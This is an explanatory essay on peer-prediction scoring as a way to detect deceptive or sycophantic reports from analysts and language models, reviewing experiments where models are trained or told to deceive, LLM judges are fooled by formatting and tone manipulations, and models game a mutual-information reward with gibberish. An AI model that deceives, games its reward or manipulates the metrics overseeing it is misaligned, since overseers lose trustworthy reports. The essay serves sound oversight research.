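How much the boss must pay per point depends on what else the agent could do. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that the agent either makes a full effort or learns nothing. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same all-or-nothing assumption when it applies peer prediction to people who train a model together. Suppose instead that the analyst can do a quick job that costs him $0.10 and makes him right 70% of the time. If his colleague is careful, the quick job scores 0.12. At $10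 per point, it leaves him $1.10, while the careful job leaves him $0.90, so he does the quick one. The boss has to pay more than about $13.33 per point to get careful work.

Larger payments also expose the analyst to more risk. An analyst who dislikes risk might prefer an answer that pays less on average but more reliably. Miller and colleagues suggest comparing each report with several others and averaging the scores, or paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. With tickets, a higher score means a better chance of winning, so even a cautious analyst who wants the prize should aim for the highest average score.

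The same scaling can counteract a wish to please. Suppose the analyst's evidence points to no, but he knows the boss wants to hear yes. He has a 68% chance of agreeing with an honest colleague if he says no and a 32% chance if he says yes, so each lie lowers his score by an average of 0.36, or $3.60 at $10 per point. He will tell the truth unless pleasing the boss is worth more to him than that. But the penalty depends on the colleague being honest. If the colleague has also heard what the boss wants and says yes to everything, the lie costs the analyst nothing.

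## Do information-based scores resist manipulation in practice?

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information between two reports, which nobody can calculate for long texts. A boss has to estimate it, usually with a language model, and an analyst who can't add information might still be able to raise the estimate. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues work out how much he could gain. If, for example, the estimates are off by at most 0.05 on average however he rewrites his reports, rewriting can raise his average score by at most 0.10. That happens if the estimates are 0.05 too low before he rewrites and 0.05 too high afterwards. But nobody knows in advance how large the errors will be on text written to inflate the estimate, so researchers have to measure them.

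### Predicting one answer from another

Qiu and colleagues tested the method described earlier, in which an answer earns points by helping a small "expert" model to predict someone else's answer. To score one answer, they follow these steps:

1. Two participants answer the same question separately. The method scores one of them, the source. The other is the target.
2. The expert reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, which show how each of them tends to answer.
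3. The expert reads the new question and the source's answer. The researchers record how likely it then considers the target's exact answer.
4. They repeat the second and third steps without showing the expert any of the source's answers.
5. The source's score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

If the source's answer makes the target's answer twice as likely, the source scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Each participant acts as the source for every other participant, and its final score is the average of its scores as a source.

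The expert only has to detect connections, such as two solutions setting up the same equation. It doesn't have to solve the problem or rate anything. The answers included the participants' reasoning, which made up most of the text the expert had to predict.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, including mathematics, medicine and law. They had answer keys, but used them only to check the results.

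### Restoring a deceptive model to honesty

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues deliberately lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and scored them with an expert of only 135 million parameters. They then used 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to train the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

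This restored most of the lost accuracy. When an LLM judge chose the better answers instead, the model recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The expert was about one-sixtieth the size of the model it helped train, so a weak supervisor may be able to correct a much stronger model.

The experiment was fairly easy in that three of the four copies answered honestly, and the score only had to pick out their answers. The researchers also fixed all the pairs before training began, so the model could not try an answer, see its score and look for a better trick, as an analyst who wanted a bonus might.

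### Weak experts and strong deceivers

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores identify deceptive answers when the expert is much smaller than the participants. The experts ranged from 0.135 to 7 billion parameters, and the participants from 2 to 27 billion. In each run, the participants were all copies of one model, and some were told to give false but convincing answers.

LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better at identifying deception as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

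Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant makes little difference. Suppose a strong expert already gives the target's answer a probability of 90%. An honest source might raise that to 95% and a deceptive one lower it to 85%, for scores of 0.05 and −0.06. A weak expert might start at 25%, rise to 75% after an honest answer and fall to 10% after a deceptive one, for scores of 1.10 and −0.92, which are much easier to tell apart.

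Their other results fit this explanation less well. In a further test, they ran one honest and one deceptive copy of each model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. It did so on 80% of questions when an expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored models with 7 billion, and on 81% when the expert was the larger model, with 7 billion parameters to the scored models' 1.5 billion. When an expert with 3 billion parameters scored models with 7 billion, the honest copy scored higher only 44% of the time. The choice of expert matters, and the size gap doesn't fully determine which one works.

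Honesty is also different from correctness. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.19. With an expert of 7 billion, it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. An LLM judge of the same size reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are low for statistical reasons when one variable can only be right or wrong, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation.

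Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A principal deciding whether to fund a project can't assume a method will work for her just because it works in mathematics.

Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best one. This is sensible, but the principal must be able to check the answers to some questions, and those questions must resemble the ones she can't check.

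The results on MisleadLM are better evidence that the method can detect realistic deception, because this model learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to. Small experts again identified its answers better than larger ones did.

When comparing two models, the method takes a similar amount of time per model to an LLM judge. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on the whole set of questions, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, takes 20–80 hours on one AI chip, while an LLM judge takes 10–30 hours for a single model. But the number of ways to assign the roles of source and target grows roughly with the square of the number of participants, from 2 with two participants to 90 with ten.

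### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo ask a language model the simpler question of whether two answers seem to come from the same source, such as the same news article. They compare this critic with an LLM judge that picks the better of two answers. Both use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so any difference in results should come from the question, not the model's ability.

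GPT-4o mini also wrote the answers, following about 30 different instructions for each text in ten collections of translations, summaries and scientific peer reviews. Some instructions called for a faithful answer or a change of style, such as poetry. Others called for a lazy answer or a deliberate distortion, such as altered facts or hints of a conspiracy.

The information score clearly separated the good-faith answers from the problematic ones in all ten collections. A judge that could see the source did so in nine, and a judge that couldn't did so in four. In three collections, the judge without the source preferred the problematic answers on average.

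For a stricter test, Robertson and Koyejo measured how often a pair of faithful answers scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic answer. This measure, the area under the curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They then changed the texts in four ways that preserved the content. The table shows the results for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Change to the texts | Information score | Judge that sees the source | Judge that doesn't |
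|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.66 | – |
| Switching between capitals and small letters | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Standard formatting with added tags | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Padding with a row of X's | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Short codes at regular intervals | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Under attack, the information score stayed between 0.71 and 0.76, while the judge that saw the source ranged from 0.54 to 0.67. But Robertson and Koyejo report this comparison for only one of the ten collections, and they added the measure after registering their main hypotheses. The attacks also raised the average information score slightly, by 0.03 to 0.11, so an agent paid by the point might still find some attacks worthwhile.

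The information score's advantage over judges also depends on the model. Robertson and Koyejo repeated the main comparison on two collections with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. In both, the judge that saw the source separated good-faith from problematic answers better than the information score did. They didn't repeat the attacks with the larger model. A principal who has the source and a capable judge may do better with the judge, at least until agents start to manipulate it.

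### Recognisable but wrong

The information score performed worst on peer reviews. It reached only 0.54 on the stricter test, barely better than guessing, and the judge scored 0.48. A review reduces a long paper to a few opinions, so two honest reviews may have little in common. This is worrying because an analyst's advice on a project is more like a review than a translation.

The critic barely distinguishes faithful AI reviews from lazy or inaccurate reviews. Faithful AI reviews scored 0.90 on average, while lazy reviews and reviews that misreported the paper's results both scored 0.89. Reviews by human experts scored lower, at 0.82. A lazy review can mention enough of the paper's topic to be recognisable without containing anything useful.

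News summaries show a similar weakness. Summaries with invented hints of a conspiracy averaged an information score of 0.62, almost the same as the 0.64 for summaries written by people. They still contain the article's names and events, so the critic can easily match them to the article. The judge did much worse, giving the conspiracy versions 0.70 and the human summaries 0.23 even though it could see the article. The human summaries were less than half as long as the faithful AI ones, which may explain part of their low score.

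Asking about a shared source therefore protects against some of a judge's mistakes, but it doesn't check whether everything in an answer is true.

### How much information a sample can certify

The earlier limit of about 19 bits from 100 pairs comes from a theorem by Robertson and Koyejo. It applies to a principal who wants a guarantee, such as "these two agents' reports share at least 25 bits", and who looks only at which pairs of reports recur.

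The theorem defines a number M:

M = 2 × k × N²

N is the number of pairs in the sample, and 1/k is an allowance for unlucky samples. With 100 pairs and k at 20, M is 400,000. If the guarantee must be right 95% of the time, then at least 90% of the time it can't exceed the following limits:

Shannon information: log₂ M = 18.6 bits

total-variation information: 1 − 1/M = 0.9999975

For example, if every report names one of 400,000 equally common topics, and the two reports in a pair always name the same one, they share 18.6 bits. In about 99% of samples of 100 pairs, every pair would have a different topic. If there were billions of topics instead, the reports would share more bits, but the sample would look the same. A principal who guaranteed 25 bits whenever she saw such a sample would almost always be wrong if there were only 400,000 topics, and she can't tell from the sample which case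 she is in.

Doubling the sample raises the limit by only 2 bits, so guaranteeing 50 bits would take at least 5.3 million pairs. Two reports of a few hundred words could easily share more than 50 bits. The total-variation form can't exceed 1, so the limit barely affects it.

This comparison somewhat favours total variation. A score close to 1 means only that someone could nearly always tell real pairs from shuffled ones. Reports that share 20 bits and reports that share 200 could both score close to 1, so the score can't reward a detailed report much more than one that is just easy to recognise. The theorem also covers the worst case for a principal who ignores the content of the reports, whereas a language model reads that content. The theorem gives a reason to distrust large estimates of Shannon information, but it doesn't show that total variation picks out better work.

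The total-variation form does have a practical advantage. According to *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025), it is the only measure in its family for which the best possible critic needs to answer only yes or no. Any chatbot can do that, whereas the method of Qiu and colleagues needs the probabilities of individual words, which some companies don't reveal. Apart from sampling luck, a poor critic's success rate can understate the shared information but not overstate it. With 100 real pairs and 100 shuffled ones, luck would typically move the score by no more than about 0.07.

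### Agreement with raters and resistance to manipulation

Researchers usually check a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings. Xu and colleagues call a metric statistically aligned if the two agree. They call it strategically aligned if agents can't raise their scores without adding relevant information. If a teacher marks essays by length, her marks might be statistically aligned for years because good students tend to write more. Once students find out how she marks, though, they can raise their marks by padding their essays.

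Xu and colleagues tested both properties on seven collections of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They made answers worse in six ways:

- replacing the answer with one to a different task
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a model fill the gaps
- rewriting the answer from a headline, an abstract or the question alone
- cutting it to about a tenth of its length
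- reversing its verdict

A good metric should give these versions lower scores. A model also changed the answer in six ways that add no information, by rephrasing it, adding empty filler, or making its opinions more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. These changes shouldn't raise the score.

One of the metrics was new. It splits a reference answer into separate claims and asks a language model whether the agent's answer supports each one. It then does the same with reference answers from other tasks:

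score = share of claims supported in the matching reference − share supported in unrelated references

If an answer supports 6 of 10 claims in the matching reference and 1 in 10 elsewhere, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

The table compares this metric with Robertson and Koyejo's whole-report critic, four LLM judges and GEM, an older metric that measures how much an answer raises the probability of the reference's exact words. The correlations are averages over the four collections with suitable human ratings.

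| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Worse answers it failed to mark down (of 37 tests) | Manipulations that raised its score (of 30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, claim by claim | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |
| Information, whole report | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| Information, exact words (GEM) | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
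| Judge: GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |

The judges agreed best with human raters, but manipulation raised their scores in most tests. A developer who chose a metric only for its agreement with human raters would pick one of the easiest to manipulate. The same Claude Haiku 4.5 model failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge and none when it checked for shared information, so the difference came from how Xu and colleagues used it.

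### What the counts leave out

The number of manipulations a metric resists isn't enough to judge it by. A metric that gave every answer the same score would pass all 30 manipulation tests but fail all 37 tests in which an answer had got worse. The whole-report critic partly resembles that metric, because it missed 15 of those 37 cases. The claim-by-claim metric detected 34 of them, so its perfect record against manipulation is much more convincing.

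The counts also treat small and large effects alike. Making peer reviews more positive raised GPT-4o mini's scores by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations, while rephrasing conference reviews raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by only 0.25. Some of that smaller rise may be deserved if the principal wants to reward clear writing as well as information, since a reorganised review can be easier to follow.

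The claim-by-claim metric failed three times, each time by not significantly lowering the scores of answers that a model had rewritten from a headline or a question alone. The two strongest judges often scored such answers higher than the originals, by more than a standard deviation on medical questions. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure to detect missing evidence. But Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote these versions and may have enough medical knowledge to improve on the original answer without seeing any evidence, so the higher scores may have been correct on this test.

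In five of the seven collections, the metrics compared each answer with a reference answer supplied with the data. A principal who can't check the truth has no such reference, only other agents' reports. The other two collections, conference reviews and student peer grading, are closer to her situation. The claim-by-claim metric passed every test in both, which is encouraging, but neither collection included agents who had colluded or copied the same mistake.

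The metric's formula also doesn't penalize false claims that an answer adds, because it only counts how many of the reference's claims the answer supports. An analyst who included everything his colleague found and then invented a serious risk would usually lose no points. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, because their manipulations changed the tone and wording of answers without adding facts.

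Measuring information also doesn't guarantee a sensible score. Xu and colleagues tried 12 ways of estimating it, and several gave scores that fell as human ratings rose. On student peer grading, one had a correlation of −0.40 with the human ratings. They used those ratings to decide which versions to test further, so a principal without ratings could easily pick a bad one.

GEM's seven failures also matter for Qiu and colleagues' method, which uses essentially the same formula. Under Robertson and Koyejo's attacks, two scores based on word probabilities fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with at least 0.71 for the yes-or-no critic. Both results suggest that agents can more easily manipulate a score based on exact wording. However, GEM's failures were often small, and nobody has run the same tests on Qiu and colleagues' version, which uses much smaller experts.

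### Training against the score

Almost all the manipulation in these experiments came from an instruction to deceive or from a fixed edit. MisleadLM had instead learned to mislead, but its targets were human raters rather than an information-based score. Most of the models were also small or old compared with those companies now use. None of the experiments included an agent that could see its score, try thousands of variations and keep whatever scored highest.

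A company's training process does this, and an ambitious analyst does it more slowly. Such an agent might discover the shared but unhelpful detail that Robertson and Koyejo warn about. An analyst, for example, might list every supplier's address and every invoice number. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because those details are real evidence about which project he studied.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar score repeatedly during training. Three small models answered mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. After five rounds of training without an answer key, average accuracy on three sets of problems had risen by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points. The gains tended to level off with further rounds.

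This shows that the signal can be useful, but doesn't test whether it resists manipulation. Feng and colleagues used the score to set how strongly each model learned from its own answer. A model changed less if its answer already helped to predict the reference. Training didn't reward high scores, so it created no incentive to inflate them.

*UpSkill* (2026) describes training language models to produce varied answers with a different reward, a form of mutual information. In some runs, the models raised the reward by producing distinct kinds of gibberish, which can have high mutual information as long as each kind is easy to tell from the others. Some models ended up repeating the same word or phrase endlessly. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one used in training on human preferences, greatly reduced the problem.

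Gibberish would score lower if an agent were scored against honest colleagues, because it wouldn't help anyone predict their reports. The agent could still find subtler ways to exploit the critic's errors. Xu and colleagues propose tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information. Developers could also train a model on an information-based score for much longer than Qiu and colleagues did, using questions with a hidden answer key, and check whether accuracy keeps rising with the score. If the score kept rising while accuracy fell, the model would have learned to exploit the metric. Until someone runs such a test, these scores are safer for comparing agents that haven't trained on them than for training or paying agents.

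## What if every agent echoes the same opinion?

Peer prediction scores an analyst against a colleague's report instead of the boss's opinion. This removes the yes-man's reward only if the colleague isn't a yes-man too. Bosses often announce their views, as Hanson pointed out, so both analysts may know what the boss wants to hear about every project. If both repeat it, each can predict the other's report without studying the project.

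### Two yes-men outscore two honest analysts

Suppose again that half the projects deserve funding and that each analyst's evidence is right 80% of the time. Both analysts also know the boss's opinion of each project. She favours half of them and is right 60% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The figures below are original calculations from the definition of the total-variation score, not published results.

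Two honest analysts still score 0.18. Their evidence is better than the boss's hunch, so they follow it even when she disagrees. If they both repeat her opinion instead, they agree on every project and on half of the shuffled ones, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.50.

If one analyst is honest and the other echoes, they agree on 56% of projects (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and each scores 0.06. An analyst with an honest colleague would therefore fall from 0.18 to 0.06 by echoing, and one with an echoing colleague would fall from 0.50 to 0.06 by being honest. Both patterns are stable because neither analyst can gain by changing alone, but two echoers each score almost three times as much as two honest analysts while giving the boss no new information.

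Honest analysts could score 0.50 only if they never made a mistake. Analysts who echo their boss would score 0.50 even if she chose her opinion by flipping a coin.

In a larger office where the boss picks the comparison colleague at random, echoing pays better once about 21% of colleagues do it. If careful work costs an analyst $0.90 per project and the boss pays $10 per point, the threshold falls to about 5%.

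### Why the theorems still hold

The data-processing inequality implies that an analyst can't raise his score by reworking what he knows. But he now knows both his evidence and the boss's opinion, and a single yes or no can't convey both. The inequality guarantees only that neither answer scores higher than a report containing both. Which of the two answers scores higher depends on what the colleague's report contains.

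Asking analysts to report both their evidence and the boss's opinion doesn't solve the problem. Two analysts who do this score 0.50 on the total-variation form, the same as if they had never collected any evidence.

The theorems apply to any information that reports share, whether or not it concerns the truth. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their score measures "information shared with peers, not correctness". Their proof also assumes there are no "shared coins", random events that both agents can see and act on. An announced opinion can work like such a coin, and repeating it adds the shared but unhelpful content they warn about. Xu and colleagues similarly assume that two reports have nothing in common beyond the task.

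*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that the problem is unavoidable for any score that uses only the agents' reports and requires no knowledge of how their evidence is distributed. Suppose such a score can elicit two kinds of signal, and agents score at least as high by reporting the first as by reporting the second. If the first is a cue that everyone sees without effort and the second is the careful judgement the boss wants, agents do at least as well by reporting the cue, and they avoid the effort of forming a judgement. The score can't correct for this because it can't distinguish this workplace from one where the roles of the two signals are reversed.

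The cue that every agent follows can be as trivial as an essay's length or a restaurant's decor. But analysts would have to agree in advance to fund projects with long names, whereas they could copy the boss's opinion without any agreement because it is an obvious choice.

### Rewarding only what the boss doesn't already know

The boss has an advantage over the scorer in Gao and colleagues' theorem, because she knows what the cue is. She can sort the projects into those she favoured and those she opposed, and shuffle them only within each pile:

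corrected score = agreement on the same project − agreement on shuffled projects from the same pile

Two echoers also agree on every project when the projects are shuffled within a pile, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two honest analysts each say yes to 56% of the projects she favoured and no to 56% of those she opposed. They would agree on about 51% of shuffled projects by chance (0.56² + 0.44²). They agree on 68% of unshuffled projects, so they score 0.68 − 0.51 = 0.17.

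| What the analysts do | Plain score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| One reports honestly and one echoes | 0.06 | 0 |
| Both switch half the answers that contradict the boss | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Both echo | 0.50 | 0 |

The plain score slightly rewards even analysts who give in to the boss only half the time, but the corrected score gives them a quarter of what honest analysts get.

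This correction is an example of conditional mutual information, which measures what two reports share beyond what a third piece of information already explains:

conditional information = Σ p(z) × information shared by the reports when the boss's opinion is z

Here p(z) is the share of projects on which she holds opinion z. Echoing is still stable, as babbling was, but agents no longer earn a higher reward by echoing than by being honest.

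*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) developed this approach for agents who can choose between easy and difficult ways of judging something. In its main example, students grade essays, and well-written essays are usually good. A student who checks only an essay's length and writing shares 0.919 units of information with a classmate who has also judged its quality. Judging the quality too raises this to just 0.931, which hardly justifies the effort.

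When the score excludes information already available from length and writing, the careful student earns 2.8 times as much as the superficial one, though both amounts are small (0.0115 against 0.0041). In the cheapest scheme that motivates careful grading, the teacher pays about 760 times as much per unit of information about quality as about writing.

### Correcting for what a paper's authors wrote

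*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) applies the same correction to written reviews of scientific papers. Its metric, GEM-S, is a version of GEM that gives the language model a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, before the model predicts the other review. A review therefore gets credit only for what it adds to the synopsis.

In one test, a model wrote reviews of 300 papers from the abstracts alone. These reviews scored 0.57 standard deviations below human reviews on GEM-S, but only 0.19 below on ordinary GEM. A GPT-4o judge scored the abstract-only reviews 0.72 standard deviations above the human ones.

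Several language models outscored human reviewers when the synopsis contained only the abstract, but the human reviewers scored highest when it also listed the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated themselves. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had gained by repeating the authors' points, which is close to echoing the boss, while people tended to leave those points out.

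*GEM-S* builds on a payment method from *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024). That paper proves that reviewers gain almost nothing from superficial or untruthful reviews under this method, but only if the other reviewer works hard and reports honestly.

### What the correction needs

The boss can correct only for cues she knows about and has recorded accurately. If, on one project in ten, her records differ from what both analysts heard her say, two analysts who echo her get a corrected score of 0.18. Honest analysts get 0.175, so analysts again do slightly better by echoing.

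She may also overlook a cue that both analysts follow, such as a rumour about which projects the chief executive likes. If the rumour is unrelated to her own opinion, correcting for her opinion leaves their score at 0.50.

Kong and Schoenebeck suggest asking agents to report the cues themselves. They assume that people with more expertise know what people with less would say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. Someone who knows that it is Maine can usually predict that guess. An analyst could likewise report that his evidence is against a project but that anyone who had only heard the rumour would support it. This works only if the boss pays enough to make careful work worthwhile for at least two agents.

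The more accurate the boss's own opinion is, the lower the corrected score for honest work. If she were right 95% of the time, two honest analysts would score only 0.03. That is reasonable, since she has less to learn from them, but she would have to pay about five times as much per point to get the same effort.

### Language models that share their mistakes

Language models can give the same wrong answer even if nobody has suggested it to them. They learn from much of the same text, and some learn from other models' answers.

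Suppose two models are each right about 80% of projects, and each shares half of its mistakes with the other. They agree on 80% of projects and score 0.30, although they are no more accurate than the honest analysts who scored 0.18. A human expert who was right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would score only 0.24 against either model. The less accurate model would score higher because it makes many of the same mistakes as its peer.

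*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

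Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which could explain part of this agreement. But a peer-prediction score rewards shared mistakes whatever their cause. Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

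similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agree on 91%, halfway between 82% and full agreement, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable ability from other developers.

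LLM judges have the same weakness. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

Both studies cover models from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, current models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

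Agreement is especially misleading on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three standard tests, 13–22% of these unanimous answers were wrong; on a much harder test, 79% were. An instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved counter-evidence helped, but it overturned only 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers on the standard tests, compared with 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones.

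Agreement between different models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used consensus among models to choose from 12 answers to each question, and this beat using a single model as a checker on all seven benchmarks. On a 2024 mathematics competition, consensus chose correctly 57% of the time, against 30% for the single checker. But the models also shared some errors, which consensus can't detect, and the experiment gave them no reason to agree with a boss.

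A developer can't correct for agents' shared mistakes as easily as a boss can correct for her own opinion, because nobody has a list of those mistakes. The developer could partly make up for this by recording a standard model's answers and rewarding only information beyond them. Comparing models with people also helps. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that their metric might unfairly rank GPT-4o first if all the reviews used for comparison came from GPT-4o.

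### When most agents deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested how their scores change as deception becomes more common. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered each question, and the researchers told one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but when two or three copies deceived, they scored higher than the honest ones.

An expert with 360 million parameters did better. Its scores still favoured the honest copies when half the group deceived, and were mixed when three of the four did. With this expert, a copy that switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same would generally have lost points, however many of the others were deceiving.

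A small expert may therefore offer some protection against a dishonest majority. But Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only agents who deceive alone, and the researchers describe collusion as an unsolved problem. Their experiment varied the number of deceivers but didn't give them a shared opinion to repeat. Deceivers' answers are harder to predict from one another when each invents its own falsehood than when all repeat the same opinion. In a closer test, researchers would tell every copy what the boss believes and then train the copies on their scores.

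### Varied agents, hidden opinions and occasional checks

Hiding the boss's opinion lowers the score that agents get by echoing it. If two analysts had to guess her opinion, and each independently guessed right 70% of the time, echoing their guesses would get them a plain score of 0.08, less than half of what two honest analysts get. Echoing would score as well as honesty only if they guessed right 80% of the time, as often as their own evidence is right. It may be hard to stop a boss from announcing her views, but a developer can often leave such views out of a language model's instructions. Leaving them out won't remove mistakes the models learned in training.

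Using varied agents addresses those mistakes more directly. Choosing models from different companies is easy, but Kim and Goel's findings suggest it removes only part of the overlap. Giving agents different evidence or including human experts would probably help more.

Occasional checks against the truth are the strongest remedy when they are possible. Suppose that after the analysts report, the boss picks a few projects at random and has a trusted expert find the right answers. On these projects, an analyst's score is their agreement with the expert minus their agreement on shuffled projects, and the boss pays $50 per point. She pays a flat fee on the rest. An honest analyst scores 0.30 on the checked projects and an echoer scores 0.10, so honesty earns $10 more per check. If careful work costs $0.90 per project, checking just over 9% of projects makes the effort worthwhile, whatever the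 analyst's colleagues do.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of peer-prediction methods, using peer prediction on the unchecked projects never reduces the number of checks she needs. If she pays $10 per point of the plain score on unchecked projects, she has to check about 31% of all projects before a group of honest analysts earns more than a group of echoers, because the checks have to outweigh the extra pay echoers get from the peer score. With the corrected score, which pays echoers nothing, checking just over 9% is enough again.

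Gao and colleagues report that a system of checks and flat rewards worked well for student grading in a large class over three years. Teachers could mark some of the assignments themselves. A boss who never learns whether a project was worth funding has to rely on the expert's judgement instead, so the expert should form that judgement before hearing the boss's opinion.

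## Can controlled comparisons and activity records expose pleasing?

A boss who can't find a colleague with independent evidence can still test her analyst. She can vary what he hears about her opinion and see how his answer changes, or compare what he claims to have done with a record of what he did. She can run either test without knowing whether the project deserves funding.

### What an opinion is worth

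When a model shifts towards a user's opinion, part of the shift may be a reasonable response to evidence. The BASIL test by Atwell and colleagues therefore subtracts the shift that occurs when the same opinion comes from a third party.

Suppose a language model gives a claim a 50% chance of being true when no one has offered an opinion, 65% when an equally well-informed third party asserts it, and 80% when the user does. An informed opinion from anyone raises the estimate by 15 points. The additional 15 points appear only when the opinion is the user's, so that part of the increase comes from pleasing the user.

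The subtraction works only if the two people are equally informed. If the claim is about the user's own health, she may know more than a stranger, so some of the extra rise could be justified. The method can also understate pleasing. As Atwell and colleagues point out, a user who mentions only one person's opinion may be hinting that she shares it, so part of the move to 65% could also be deference to her.

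Atwell and colleagues asked six models how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it would be acceptable in a particular country. They measured shifts in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, because moving from 80% to 95% takes much stronger evidence than moving from 50% to 65%. In the example, the third party's opinion shifts the log odds by 0.62, and the user's shifts them by another 0.77.

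The extra shift for the user's opinion over the third party's ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Starting from 50%, that adds about 2 percentage points for Haiku and 26 for Llama. Raw shifts would have ranked some models wrongly. GPT-4o mini had a larger raw shift than Microsoft's Phi-4 (0.40 against 0.29) but a smaller extra shift for the user (0.08 against 0.20).

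### Checking a model against its own beliefs

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers followed from its other answers. They asked how likely a claim was before some piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate the model should reach. If its answers are 50%, 60% and 30%, for example, the estimate should be

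(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67%

Suppose the correct answer is 67%, and the model says 60% but moves to 67% once the user states her opinion. Its error disappears only because it gave in to her. Giving in reduced the error often enough to hide the problem in the averages. For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion raised the typical error by about 10 percentage points where the model had reacted too strongly to the evidence and lowered it by about 10 where it had reacted too weakly, so the error over all the questions barely changed.

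This test is less convincing than the comparison with a third party. The Bayesian estimate ignores the user's opinion, so the test counts even a reasonable response to a well-informed user as an error. The models were also inconsistent before anyone stated an opinion, typically missing their own Bayesian estimates by 20 to 45 points.

### Pushing in opposite directions

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, give a model the same question with opposite opinions attached, such as "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case". They then compare how often it gives one chosen answer:

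score = log₁₀ (share of yeses when pushed towards yes / share of yeses when pushed towards no)

A model that answers yes 80% of the time when given one opinion and 40% when given the other scores 0.30. A score of zero means the opinion made no difference, and a negative score means the model's answers moved away from it.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three collections. On Reddit posts about personal disputes, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. A score of 0.52 means Mistral was about 3.3 times as likely to blame the person who wrote the post when the user blamed them. User opinions expressed with more certainty generally had a larger effect.

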